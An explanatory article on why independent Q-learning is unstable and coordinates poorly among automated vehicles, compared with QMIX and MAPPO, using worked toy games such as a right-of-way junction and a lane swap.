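# Why Independent Q-Learning Struggles When Vehicles Must Cooperate, Compared with QMIX and MAPPO

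## What do vehicles have to learn when they share a road?

In cooperative driving, several automated vehicles must merge, change lanes or cross a junction without hitting anything or holding up traffic. Many researchers approach this through multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each automated vehicle is an agent that tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and over many thousands of attempts shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Human-driven cars do not learn in this setting and are part of the environment, along with the road layout and the traffic rules.

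Under independent Q-learning (IQL), each vehicle estimates the future reward from each of its possible actions and treats the other learning vehicles as part of the environment. QMIX combines the vehicles' separate estimates into one team estimate and trains them all on it. MAPPO trains each vehicle's policy, its rule for choosing actions, with the help of a critic, an estimator that uses information from every vehicle during training. Han, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *A Differentiated Reward Method for Reinforcement Learning based Multi-Vehicle Cooperative Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran all three methods on the same simulated four-lane road. The independent Q-learners' training curves fluctuated strongly under every reward function, even after tuning, while MAPPO's settled. Han, Zhang and Meng think the likely reason is that independent learning copes badly with cooperative driving, but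 they ran no experiment to isolate the cause. Judging their explanation requires knowing what the vehicles were learning, from which signals, and with how much help from one another.

### One merge in detail

Chen, Hajidavalloo and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic*, simulate a merge on a 520-metre road. The merge lane opens at the 320-metre mark and ends 100 metres later. In the densest traffic, four to six automated cars and three to five human-driven ones start at 25 to 27 metres per second, some on the through lane and some on the ramp. The simulated human drivers follow standard formulas for keeping distance and changing lanes, plus a little random noise. Ideally, cars on the through lane speed up or slow down to open a gap, and ramp cars adjust their speed and merge promptly.

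A learning car observes its five nearest neighbours within 150 metres along the road. For each, it gets five numbers: whether a vehicle is there, and the vehicle's relative position and speed, both measured along and across the road. It does not observe where a neighbour wants to go or what that neighbour will do next. Every 0.2 seconds the car picks one of five actions (turn left, turn right, cruise, speed up, slow down), and a conventional controller turns the choice into steering and throttle.

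The reward has four parts. A collision scores −1. Speed scores from 0 at 10 metres per second up to 1 at 30. The gap to the car in front lowers the reward when it is shorter than 1.2 seconds and raises it when it is longer. A merging penalty grows as a ramp car nears the end of its lane without having merged. Chen and colleagues multiply these parts by 200, 1, 4 and 4 respectively. A collision therefore subtracts 200, twice the most that the speed term can add over an episode of 100 decisions. After weighting, the merging penalty is about 0.3 per decision halfway along the ramp and 4 at the end.

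These weights affect how the cars drive. In medium traffic, a collision weight of 10 produced a collision rate of 0.1 and an average speed of 24.77 metres per second. A weight of 200 reduced the collision rate to zero and the speed to 24.08, while a weight of 10,000 only slowed the cars further, to 23.62.

Chen and colleagues built this merge on highway-env, a lightweight simulator for tactical decisions such as lane changes. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes three other common simulators. SUMO simulates traffic on large road networks and lets users customise the scenarios. MetaDrive can generate a practically unlimited variety of road scenarios, and it runs fast because it gives the vehicles lists of numbers instead of detailed images. CARLA renders 3D streets with weather, pedestrians and simulated cameras and lidar.

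### The formal model

Researchers usually model such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it with nine components. The table lists each component's symbol and what the component represents in the merge.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the merge |
|---|---|---|
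| $\mathbb{I}$ | the agents | the four to six automated cars |
| $\mathbb{S}$ | the possible states $s$ of the world | position and speed of every vehicle, human-driven ones included |
| $\mathbb{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | the five manoeuvres |
| $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ | probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$ | vehicle physics and the human drivers' reactions |
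| $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ | the team reward | one number for all cars, such as the average of their scores |
| $\mathbb{O}_i$ | what agent $i$ may observe | the twenty-five numbers |
| $O$ | probability of each set of observations, given the joint action and the new state | which vehicles are in range |
| $\mathcal{H}$ | the horizon, or number of decisions | 100 |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards | 0.99 |

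At each step, all agents act at the same time, and their actions together form the joint action $\mathbf{a} = \langle a_1, \dots, a_n \rangle$. The world then moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. An agent's policy $\pi_i$ maps its history $h_i$, meaning its own past actions and observations, to its next action. The task is to find the policies, one per agent, that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decision every 0.2 seconds, a reward about 14 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one.

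The problem is hard because $T$ and $R$ depend on what every agent does, while $\pi_i$ depends only on what agent $i$ has seen and done. Six cars with five actions each have 15,625 joint actions at every step, and no car observes the others' choices. Computing an exact optimum is infeasible for realistic problems. Amato notes that solving a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential effort in the worst case, compared with polynomial effort when one decision-maker sees the full state. *CARGO* (2026) still uses the model for this kind of road, describing on-ramp merging as a Dec-POMDP with added constraints and treating the human drivers as non-learning.

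A much smaller Dec-POMDP will serve as the running example. Two automated cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each either goes or yields, neither can see what the other is choosing, and the episode ends after that one decision. Both cars receive the same team reward, including the one that waited:

| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | −10 | 8 |
| **Car 1 yields** | 8 | 0 |

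The numbers are invented for illustration. If one car goes and the other yields, traffic flows and the team earns a reward of 8. If both yield, neither car moves, but no one is hurt. If both go, they crash.

### Learning from reward

Q-learning maintains an estimate $Q(h, a)$, the Q-value. It stands for the total future reward, later rewards counting for less, that an agent expects after taking action $a$ with history $h$. After each decision the estimate moves part of the way towards what the agent has just experienced:

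$$Q_{\text{new}}(h,a) = (1-\alpha)\, Q(h,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad \text{where } y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h',a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $h'$ is the history with the newest action and observation added, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. The target $y$ is the reward just received plus the agent's current estimate of the best return from there on. The estimates provably converge when a single agent sees the full state, explores enough and lowers its learning rate over time.

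Independent Q-learning gives every agent its own copy of this procedure and its own estimate $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. The right-of-way game ends after one decision, so the target is just the reward. Suppose car 1 values "go" at 2 and learns at a rate of 0.1. It goes, car 2 yields, and the team reward of 8 raises the value of "go" to 2.6. Next time both cars go, and the reward of −10 lowers the value to 1.34. Car 1 took the same action in the same situation both times, and the rewards differed because of what car 2 did, but car 1's update has no term for car 2's action.

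A table with one entry per history is hopeless for driving, where positions and speeds vary continuously. The deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network $Q_\theta$, whose adjustable weights are $\theta$, and trains it to shrink the squared gap $(y - Q_\theta(h,a))^2$ between its estimate and the target $y$. Driving papers often call the independent multi-vehicle version MADQN, as Han and colleagues do. Neural networks can be unstable under this kind of training, and two devices help to steady them:

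- A replay buffer stores past experiences, and each training step draws a random sample from the store. Without it, the network would train on long runs of nearly identical moments. Han and colleagues set the size of theirs at 100,000.
- A target network, an older copy of the weights written $\theta^-$, computes the target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta^-}(h',a')$. The copy changes only at intervals, every 100 steps in the same experiment, so the target holds still in between.

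When one observation gives too little information about the situation, designers add a recurrent layer, which carries a summary of the history from step to step.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would never find out whether its estimates for the other actions were wrong. The common remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. Designers usually start ε high and lower it during training. The more agents there are, the more often at least one of them is exploring. With six cars that each explore a tenth of the time, this happens in nearly half of all time steps.

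Policy-gradient methods skip the detour through Q-values. A network outputs a probability for each action, $\pi(a|h)$, and training adjusts its weights $\psi$ directly:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha \gamma^t G \, \nabla \log \pi(a|h)$$

$G$ is the discounted reward collected from step $t$ to the end of the episode, so actions that preceded high totals become more probable. $G$ is very noisy because it reflects everything that happened after an action as well as the action itself. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value $V(h)$ of a given situation, and they replace $G$ with $r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$. This quantity is positive when the action turned out better than the critic's estimate. It approximates the advantage, which is the difference between the value of an action and the value of the situation. After training, the policy network (the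 actor) drives without the critic. These methods usually learn from data that the current policy has just produced, whereas a DQN reuses older experience from its buffer.

### Who gets the reward, and who shares what

A method's name does not specify which reward each vehicle receives, what the vehicles share during training, or what they share while driving. Papers on cooperative driving often fail to distinguish these three design choices.

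Rewards range from selfish to collective. *COIN* (2026) combines an individual reward for progress along the lane, speed and how the trip ends with a global reward, the average over all active vehicles. Chen and colleagues give each car the average reward of itself and its neighbours. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) gives each vehicle an adjustable mixture of $(1-\lambda)$ times its own reward plus $\lambda$ times the summed rewards of the vehicles within communication range, so $\lambda = 0$ is pure self-interest. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles Control*, Hua, Qi and colleagues (2023) also distinguish between giving every agent the same reward and letting individual rewards differ while the group aims to maximise their average.

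The choice of reward can decide whether training works. Chen and colleagues trained the same algorithm with neighbourhood rewards and with the average reward over all cars, using three random seeds (separate training runs with different random numbers). The global average did reasonably well with few cars but ended below zero in the densest traffic, and the neighbourhood reward did better throughout. They attribute this to credit assignment, working out how much each agent contributed to a team reward, which gets harder as the average includes more cars' luck and mistakes.

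Strictly, the problem is a Dec-POMDP only if all agents receive the same team reward. If they have individual rewards, it is a partially observable stochastic game, in which one agent's gain may be another's loss. Papers use the term more loosely. *CARGO*, for example, calls its problem a Dec-POMDP but defines a separate environment reward for each vehicle.

During training, each vehicle may learn only from its own experience. A common alternative is parameter sharing, in which all agents use the same neural network but feed it their own observations. Everyone's experience then trains one set of weights, and the number of cars can change from one episode to the next. The cars can still behave differently because they observe different things, and designers sometimes add each agent's index number to its input to increase the differences. Chen and colleagues train a single network for both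 ramp and through-lane cars.

Vehicles can share more when they train in a simulator, which has access to every vehicle's observations and actions. In centralised training with decentralised execution, agents use this shared information while learning, but each acts only on its own observations afterwards. QMIX and MAPPO both take this approach. Hua and colleagues list three drawbacks of a central trainer: it can require substantial resources at scale, it pools data that vehicle owners may want to keep private, and it is a single point of failure. These drawbacks matter most when vehicles learn on real roads, and much less in a simulator.

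Parameter sharing makes it harder to distinguish independent learning from centralised learning. Amato counts it as a form of centralised training, since vehicles that each learned alone on the road could not share a network. By that standard, many "independent" learners in the literature are only partly independent. An algorithm's name doesn't settle the question either, as Chen and colleagues use "MAPPO" for a single-agent policy-gradient algorithm extended to many cars by parameter sharing, and don't mention a critic that uses information from all the cars.

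Methods also differ in what vehicles share while driving. At one extreme, a single controller picks the joint action for all of them, which becomes unmanageable as the number of possible combinations grows. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) sorts methods by whether training and execution are centralised or decentralised, but the many methods in which cars exchange messages on the road don't fit neatly into that scheme. In *IntNet* (2026), cars send messages to others within 60 metres, a limit chosen to match a real short-range radio standard. In *Z-Merge* (Ibork, Won and Das, 2025), a roadside unit gives merging cars information about whole zones of the road.

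Han and colleagues also let connected vehicles use roadside infrastructure to share what they perceive while driving, and the reward covers the whole scene. Their independent Q-learners thus had a common goal and a fair amount of common information, so limited perception is a less likely cause of the unsteady curves.

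## Why does a vehicle's Q-learning become unstable when the others learn too?

Another possible cause of the unsteady curves is that each car's learning problem changes while the car learns. To find where the change enters, take car $i$ and assume for now that it observes the full state $s$. The simulator computes the reward and the next state from the joint action, but car $i$'s Q-values have entries only for its own action $a_i$. The car therefore experiences an average over whatever the other cars do:

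$$r_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}|s)\, R(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

$$P_i(s'|s,a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i}|s)\, T(s, (a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}), s')$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other cars, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the probability of that combination, which is the product of the individual cars' action probabilities. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put these averages into the equation that defines car $i$'s correct Q-values:

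$$Q_i^*(s,a_i) = r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_i(s'|s,a_i) \max_{a'} Q_i^*(s',a')$$

$R$ and $T$ include the vehicle physics, the road and the human drivers, and they stay the same throughout training. Only $\pi_{-i}$ changes, but it appears in both averages, so the rewards and transitions that vehicle $i$ learns from also change. This is called non-stationarity. For example, early in training, a ramp car that speeds up may hit a through-lane car that is acting at random. Later, the through-lane car may have learned to open a gap, so the same manoeuvre in the same situation earns a good reward and leads to a different next state.

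The convergence proof for single-agent Q-learning assumes that $r_i$ and $P_i$ do not change. On average, each update then moves the estimates towards the only solution of the Bellman equation, and a shrinking learning rate smooths out the noise. Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, point out that the proof still holds with other agents present as long as they keep their policies fixed. When they learn too, the equation has a new solution after every policy change. Partial observation complicates this, because the average update then also depends on what the other cars have probably seen.

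### Two cars that keep switching

In the right-of-way game the episode ends after one decision, so only the reward drifts. If the partner goes with probability $p$, then Go is worth $8(1-p) - 10p = 8 - 18p$ and Yield is worth $8p$. Go is better when $p$ is below 4/13, or about 0.31. Suppose each car explores 10% of the time, choosing either action with equal probability. Then a car that prefers Yield still goes 5% of the time, and one that prefers Go goes 95% of the time.

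| Partner's preference | $p$ | Value of Go | Value of Yield | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0.05 | 7.1 | 0.4 | Go |
| Go | 0.95 | −9.1 | 7.6 | Yield |

If both cars prefer Yield, each learns that Go is better, and both switch. They then crash most of the time, so each learns that Yield is better, and both switch back. Each car correctly learns the best response to its partner's previous behavior. Over a full cycle, the team's average reward is about −3.8 per decision, compared with about 6.8 if one car went and the other yielded, with the same exploration.

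A falling exploration rate can start the cycle. While both cars act entirely at random, Go is worth −1 and Yield 4, so both learn to prefer Yield. Go becomes worth more than Yield when the exploration rate drops to about 62%, and two cars on the same schedule reach that point at the same time.

The cycle ends if the cars revise their choices at different times. If car 1 revises first, it switches to Go while car 2 is still yielding. Car 2 then finds that Yield is worth 7.6 and Go −9.1, so it keeps yielding, and neither car has a reason to change its choice again. Ordinary step-by-step Q-learning often creates this difference by chance. When car 1 explores Go while car 2 yields, both receive 8. Car 1's update raises its value for Go and car 2's raises its value for Yield, which moves them toward different choices.

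Parameter sharing can prevent two cars from learning different preferences. If both use one network and feed it identical observations, they get identical Q-values and always prefer the same action, whatever they experience. The network can learn a rule like "the closer car goes" only if its inputs differ, for example in which car is closer to the junction or in each car's index number. Observations nearly always differ in real merges, but nearly identical ones will usually produce nearly identical Q-values.

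Greedy action selection also magnifies small errors. Suppose car 1 values Go at 2.45 and Yield at 2.46, so it goes 5% of the time. One good outcome nudges Go up to 2.47, and now it goes 95% of the time. Car 1's estimate moved by 0.02, and the value of Go to car 2 fell from 7.1 to −9.1. Boltzmann exploration is gentler. It picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where the temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. At $\tau = 1$ the same nudge would raise car 1's chance of going by half a percentage point and lower the value of car 2's Go by about 0.09. (The clipped policy updates in MAPPO limit such jumps in another way.)

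However, smoother choices do not always make learning stable. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two Boltzmann Q-learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player always gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. With a temperature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, the players settled when the discount factor was below about 0.75 and oscillated indefinitely when it was higher. In one run with a discount factor of 0.8, cooperation appeared stable for about two million steps before it collapsed.

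Goll and colleagues trace the oscillation to a lag. Q-learning updates only the value of the action taken, so the value of a rarely chosen action goes out of date while the partner's behavior changes. By the time that value catches up, the partner's behavior has changed again. The players in this game have partly opposed interests, unlike cars with a team reward, and the 0.75 threshold is specific to the game's payoffs and temperature. But the lag would affect any learner that updates only the value of the action it took.

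### What the replay buffer remembers

A DQN adds a second source of delay, because its replay buffer holds records of how partners used to behave. Suppose a car's buffer contains equal numbers of decisions from a period when both cars preferred Yield and a period when both preferred Go. The car chose Go nineteen times as often in the second period, so 95% of its Go entries come from that period, when its partner was usually going too. Over the whole buffer, Go averages −8.3 and Yield 0.8.

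If the partner has since returned to yielding, Go is actually worth 7.1. The car keeps yielding anyway, and so does its partner, which has the same kind of buffer. New Go entries come only from exploration. If the network fits the buffer averages exactly, Go's estimated value exceeds Yield's only once data from the crash-prone period has fallen to about 4% of the buffer. Then both cars go, and a few new crashes lower the average again. The cars therefore alternate between long gridlock and short bursts of collisions.

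Han and colleagues' independent learners also used a large replay buffer, so stale data could well have contributed to their fluctuating curves. How much it contributed depends on how fast the cars' policies were changing, which we cannot tell from the buffer size alone.

### Repairs, from Tan's hunters to replay

In 1993, Ming Tan compared independent and cooperating Q-learners, using tables instead of neural networks, in a task where hunters chased prey on a grid. According to *Deep Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, by Bhalla, Ganapathi Subramanian and Crowley, the hunters learned to cooperate only when they shared information, such as their observations, their policies or records of past episodes. Tan also noted that when agents learn jointly, every extra agent multiplies the number of combinations the table must hold.

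Later results with tables are less favourable to joint learning. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026) returned to the hunting task with two predators and two prey. Central Q-learning, which stores values for the team's joint actions, did worse than independent learning on both a 5×5 and an 8×8 grid after 200,000 episodes. It helped only when the predators acted on the best joint action in the table, which shortened the hunt by 42% on the small grid when the prey were faster than the predators and stamina was unlimited. On the larger grid, the predators had mostly never tried the best joint action. One predator could catch prey alone in this task, so it is a weaker test of cooperation than merging.

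Neural networks brought in replay, and Foerster and colleagues set out to make it compatible with independent learning. Earlier researchers had kept only recent experiences or switched replay off. Foerster and colleagues tried two alternatives:

- **Importance weights.** Each stored experience includes the probability that the other agents' policies gave to the actions they took. During replay, the learner multiplies the experience's squared error by the current probability of those actions divided by the stored one. An old experience of a partner going, stored at 0.95 and replayed when the partner goes 5% of the time, gets a weight of 0.05.
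- **Fingerprints.** Each agent's observation gains two numbers, the training iteration and the current exploration rate. The network can then learn different values for different stages of training, because the numbers indicate roughly how competent the partners were.

In the right-of-way example, the weights would correct the old Go entries exactly, from −9.1 to 7.1. However, they would give a weight of 19 to the few old entries in which the partner yielded, making the estimate depend heavily on rare events. Foerster and colleagues capped the weights at 2 to control the resulting variance. With the same cap, the old Go entries would average 2.0, which is much better than −9.1 but still well below the correct 7.1.

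They tested both repairs in the combat game StarCraft, where three or five soldiers, each a separate agent with a limited view, fought an equal number of enemies. Replay without repair beat no replay in every configuration, so losing replay's steadying effect hurt learning more than the stale data did. Importance weights helped slightly, and only in networks without memory. As exploration fell, most weights became tiny, so few experiences contributed much to learning.

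Fingerprints helped networks without memory much more than recurrent networks. In the three-soldier battles, neither fingerprints nor importance weights helped the recurrent networks. Foerster and colleagues found that a recurrent network could infer the stage of training from the history it observed, since teammates that move at random probably come from an early episode. Adding importance weights to fingerprints did not help further.

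Of the two fixes, importance weights require every partner's action probabilities during training, which a simulator can supply but a fleet of separately trained cars could not. Fingerprints require only the training schedule. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier study that used fingerprints for vehicles sharing radio channels. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a third approach, in which all agents replay the same stretch of the same episodes, so their updates at least concern the same events.

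Bhalla and colleagues tried a simpler version on a simulated highway with at least two learning cars and one aggressive car that could cause crashes. They reduced the weight of each experience in proportion to its age. Training was steadier than with ordinary independent DQN, but the final reward was still poor, and lower than that of cars trained using messages from one another. The reward did not explicitly encourage cooperation, which may partly explain the poor result. The experiment shows that steadier training does not necessarily produce good driving.

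### When independent learners do settle

Non-stationarity removes the guarantee that learning will converge, but it does not mean that learning will diverge. Independent learners often do well in practice. Wang and colleagues found that independent PPO, whose agents also face changing partners, performed nearly as well as its centralised counterpart at allocating radio channels. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) also reports that independent Q-learning converged with a shared reward, and attributes this to the reward consistently favouring jointly good actions. Actions in that task do not affect the next state, so only $r_i$ drifts. Merging cars also change each other's future positions, so their state transitions drift too.

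Arslan and Yüksel gave conditions under which modified independent Q-learners provably reach an equilibrium, meaning a set of policies that no single agent can improve on alone. Their method divides training into phases:

1. Every agent keeps its policy fixed for a whole phase, apart from a little exploration. Each therefore faces a stationary problem and can learn accurate Q-values.
2. At the end of the phase, an agent that could do better switches to a best reply with some probability, and otherwise keeps its old policy. This reluctance to switch is called inertia.
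3. The agents reset their Q-values and begin the next phase.

In the right-of-way game, suppose both cars prefer the same action and each switches with probability one half. In each phase, there is a one-half chance that exactly one car switches, which ends the cycle. The chance that the cars are still stuck after ten phases is about one in a thousand, even though neither car models the other.

The guarantee holds in weakly acyclic games. In these games, agents can reach an equilibrium from any combination of policies by switching to best replies one at a time. Every game with a single team reward qualifies, because an agent that improves its own return improves everyone's, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so the improvements must eventually stop. Games with a potential function, a single quantity that rises whenever any one agent improves its own return, qualify for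 the same reason, even if the agents' rewards differ.

The equilibrium may still be poor. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) notes that Arslan and Yüksel's algorithms are not guaranteed to find the best team policy. Both equilibria of the right-of-way game give a reward of 8, but in other games independent learners can settle for a safe, mediocre action, a problem called relative overgeneralisation.

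Later work relaxed the requirements one at a time. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets agents revise their policies at different times. Because a partner may then change its policy in the middle of a phase, the learner has to forget old experience quickly, so the paper uses a constant learning rate instead of a shrinking one. Suppose a car has tried Go 1,000 times at an average of −9.1 when its partner switches to yielding. If the car's value for Go is a plain average of all its tries, it needs more than 1,400 further tries before Go overtakes Yield, compared with nine at a constant rate of 0.1.

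Another approach is to change policies more slowly than values. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, proved that independent learners converge to equilibrium when their Q-values update on a faster timescale than their policies. Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, keep the phases and the inertia but move the Q-values each agent acts on only part of the way towards the newly learned ones. They prove that, if the phases are long enough, the agents reach an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games at any fixed exploration rate, whereas Arslan and Yüksel required exploration to be small.

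Slower switching also changes which equilibrium the agents reach. In Martucci and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, a lower policy learning rate made cooperation more likely under some payoffs and mutual defection more likely under others. Heavy exploration can also destabilize a good equilibrium. In the right-of-way game, the equilibrium where one car goes and the other yields breaks down if the cars explore more than about 62% of the time. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, find a similar threshold in coordination games, where cooperation collapses if a learning partner adds too much noise. They also find that making the agents more risk-averse enlarges the unstable region.

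The proofs cover these modified algorithms, but ordinary Q-learning can still cycle in a game with a potential function. In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) had 100 simulated drivers repeatedly choose among three routes in a small road network. In equilibrium, everyone takes the shortcut and the travel time is 2. If half the drivers take each of the other two routes, it is 1.5. With 1% exploration, the drivers repeatedly jumped towards this faster split and drifted back to the shortcut.

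Drivers updated only their value for the route they had taken, so their values for the other routes became outdated, much as in Goll and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma. The cycles disappeared when drivers learned equally fast about the routes they had not taken. The cycling drivers had shorter trips on average than drivers at the equilibrium, so instability is not always harmful. In this game each driver minimises its own travel time, and the equilibrium is bad for everyone. A team reward removes this conflict between individual and shared interests, and in the right-of-way game cycling only makes the two cars worse off.

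### Which conditions driving breaks

A neural Q-learner in traffic departs from the assumptions of the phase-based proofs in several ways:

| What the proofs assume | What happens in traffic |
|---|---|
| Every agent observes the full state | A car observes only its nearest neighbours |
| A finite table, with enough visits to every entry | A neural network replaces the table, and one weight update shifts the values of many situations at once |
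| Agents hold their policies fixed for long periods, or rarely revise them | A DQN's greedy policy can change after any training step |
| Learners discard or quickly outweigh experience of old partners | A large replay buffer keeps it |
| One team reward, or a potential function | Many designers use individual or neighbourhood rewards, which may have no potential function |

*Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) points out that even agents with identical rewards may start from different Q-values. Their estimates of future reward then differ, so they can behave for a while as if their interests differed. Starting all agents from the same Q-values avoids this.

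*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) describes recent guarantees that loosen the last condition by covering games that have a potential function only approximately, up to a fixed error. The newest of these guarantees apply to policy-gradient methods, so they do not cover a DQN.

Designers of a driving simulator could fairly easily restore some of the conditions for convergence by freezing the cars' policies for a few thousand episodes at a time, adding inertia and emptying the buffer between phases. This would slow training, because each phase has to relearn values that were already mostly right. Designers could also give every car the same team reward, though this makes credit assignment harder. Full observation and a finite table are not possible on a real road, so whether neural Q-learners converge in traffic still has to be tested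 by experiment.

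## Why can independent learners settle on poor joint behaviour?

Even if learning settles and every car's Q-values are accurate for its current partners, the cars may still drive badly together. Two cars might do much better than at their equilibrium if they changed their policies together, but independent learners make such joint changes only by chance.

### Two good rules that clash

Miscoordination means that each car follows a different one of several equally good equilibria, such as the two in the right-of-way game. Cars that train together usually settle on one convention, but cars from separate training runs have no chance to do so. Suppose cars from one run learn that the car on the left goes first, and cars from another learn that the car on the right does. Each fleet earns 8 whenever its own cars meet at a junction. When a left-first car on the left meets a right-first car on the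 right, both go and crash. With the sides reversed, both yield. The average payoff over these two cases is −5.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied a simple version of this problem. In each round, two learners each picked one of two actions and received 10 if their choices matched and nothing otherwise. The independent learners explored less over time and soon chose matching actions. Over 100 trials, they settled on each of the two matching pairs about half the time.

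Claus and Boutilier also tried joint-action learners, which observe the partner's action and keep a value for every combination. These did only slightly better. A joint-action learner still has to choose its own action without knowing the partner's next one, so it averages over its beliefs about the partner:

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i, a_{-i}) \, \Pr(a_{-i})$$

That average is nearly what an independent learner estimates directly. Atif and Atif got a similar result in the hunting task, where predators that averaged a joint table over the partner's possible actions coordinated no better than independent ones.

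### The lane swap that nobody starts

Two automated cars drive side by side on a crowded road, and each needs the other's lane. If both start the swap at the same moment, one edging ahead while the other drops back, the team earns 8. If one starts alone, it cuts into an occupied lane and the team loses 12. Each car can also hold its speed or brake, and if neither starts, the team earns 0. (These numbers are invented too.)

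| | Car 2 starts | Car 2 holds | Car 2 brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 starts** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Car 1 holds** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Car 1 brakes** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Early in training, each car's partner picks its actions at random. Start then averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while Hold and Brake each average (−12 + 0 + 0)/3 = −4. Each car therefore learns not to start, which is the best response to a partner acting at random.

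More training makes this worse. If the partner starts with probability $p$, the expected reward is $20p - 12$ for Start and $-12p$ for the alternatives, so Start is better only when $p$ is above 3/8. Once both cars choose Start only when exploring, which they do 10% of the time, $p$ falls to 1/30. The expected reward is then −11.3 for Start and −0.4 for the alternatives.

This is relative overgeneralisation, which Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, describe as a preference for a worse equilibrium because each agent's part in it does better against arbitrary actions by the others. They note that it needs at least three actions per agent, which may be why small test problems seldom showed it. The same holds in the lane swap. Without Brake, a random partner would choose Start half the time, so Start would average −2 and Hold −6, and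 both cars would learn to swap. Brake offers nothing that Hold doesn't, but adding it is enough to stop them learning it. With five manoeuvres, only one of which starts the swap, Start averages −8 and the others −2.4.

The size of the penalty also matters. In the three-action game, cars facing random partners would learn to swap if the penalty for starting alone were less than 8. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, use this kind of adjustment to train agents on easier versions of the task, made by altering the reward, before transferring the learned values and the replay buffer to the real task. In the lane swap, a designer could train with a penalty of 4 and raise it to 12 once both cars reliably start. Shi and Liu also found that relative overgeneralisation affects both policy-gradient and value-based methods, and they applied their method to QMIX, so the problem is not limited to independent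 Q-learning.

Claus and Boutilier had found the same problem in two small games. In the penalty game, two learners each receive 10 if both choose $a$ or both choose $c$, and 2 if both choose $b$. They receive a penalty $k$ if one chooses $a$ and the other $c$, and nothing otherwise. With $k = -100$ and a partner who chooses at random, $a$ and $c$ average −30 and $b$ averages about 0.7. The harsher the penalty, the less often the learners reached a reward of 10. Claus and Boutilier plotted this for joint-action learners and reported the same pattern for independent ones.

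Their climbing game became a standard test:

| | Agent 2: $a$ | Agent 2: $b$ | Agent 2: $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: $a$** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: $b$** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: $c$** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The learners began by both playing $c$, for a reward of 5. One of them found that $b$ gave 6 against a partner playing $c$, and the partner then switched to $b$ too, for 7. They stayed there because a lone move to $a$ brings a penalty of 30. Each step also took longer than the last, since exploration was falling and old experience weighed increasingly heavily. Claus and Boutilier proved that both kinds of learner reach some equilibrium if learning rates and exploration fall in the right way, but not that they reach the best one.

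Joint-action learners have the information to do better. Claus and Boutilier let them rank each action by its best possible outcome instead of its average. In the penalty game with $k = -10$, this performed poorly because $a$ and $c$ could both yield 10 and the learners chose mismatched actions. When the learners multiplied the best outcome by the probability that the partner would choose the action needed for it, they reached 10 every time. An independent learner can't do this because it never observes the partner's action.

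### One reward for every car

When more than two cars share the reward, each one also has trouble estimating what its own action contributed. In a simple model, every car adds its own amount to the team reward, and car 1's better action adds 1 more than its worse one. Each other car's contribution varies between decisions with a standard deviation of 2, because that car explores and meets different traffic. If these variations are independent, the other $N-1$ cars together add noise with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{N-1}$.

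| | 2 cars | 10 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Difference made by car 1's choice | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the noise from the other cars | 2 | 6 |
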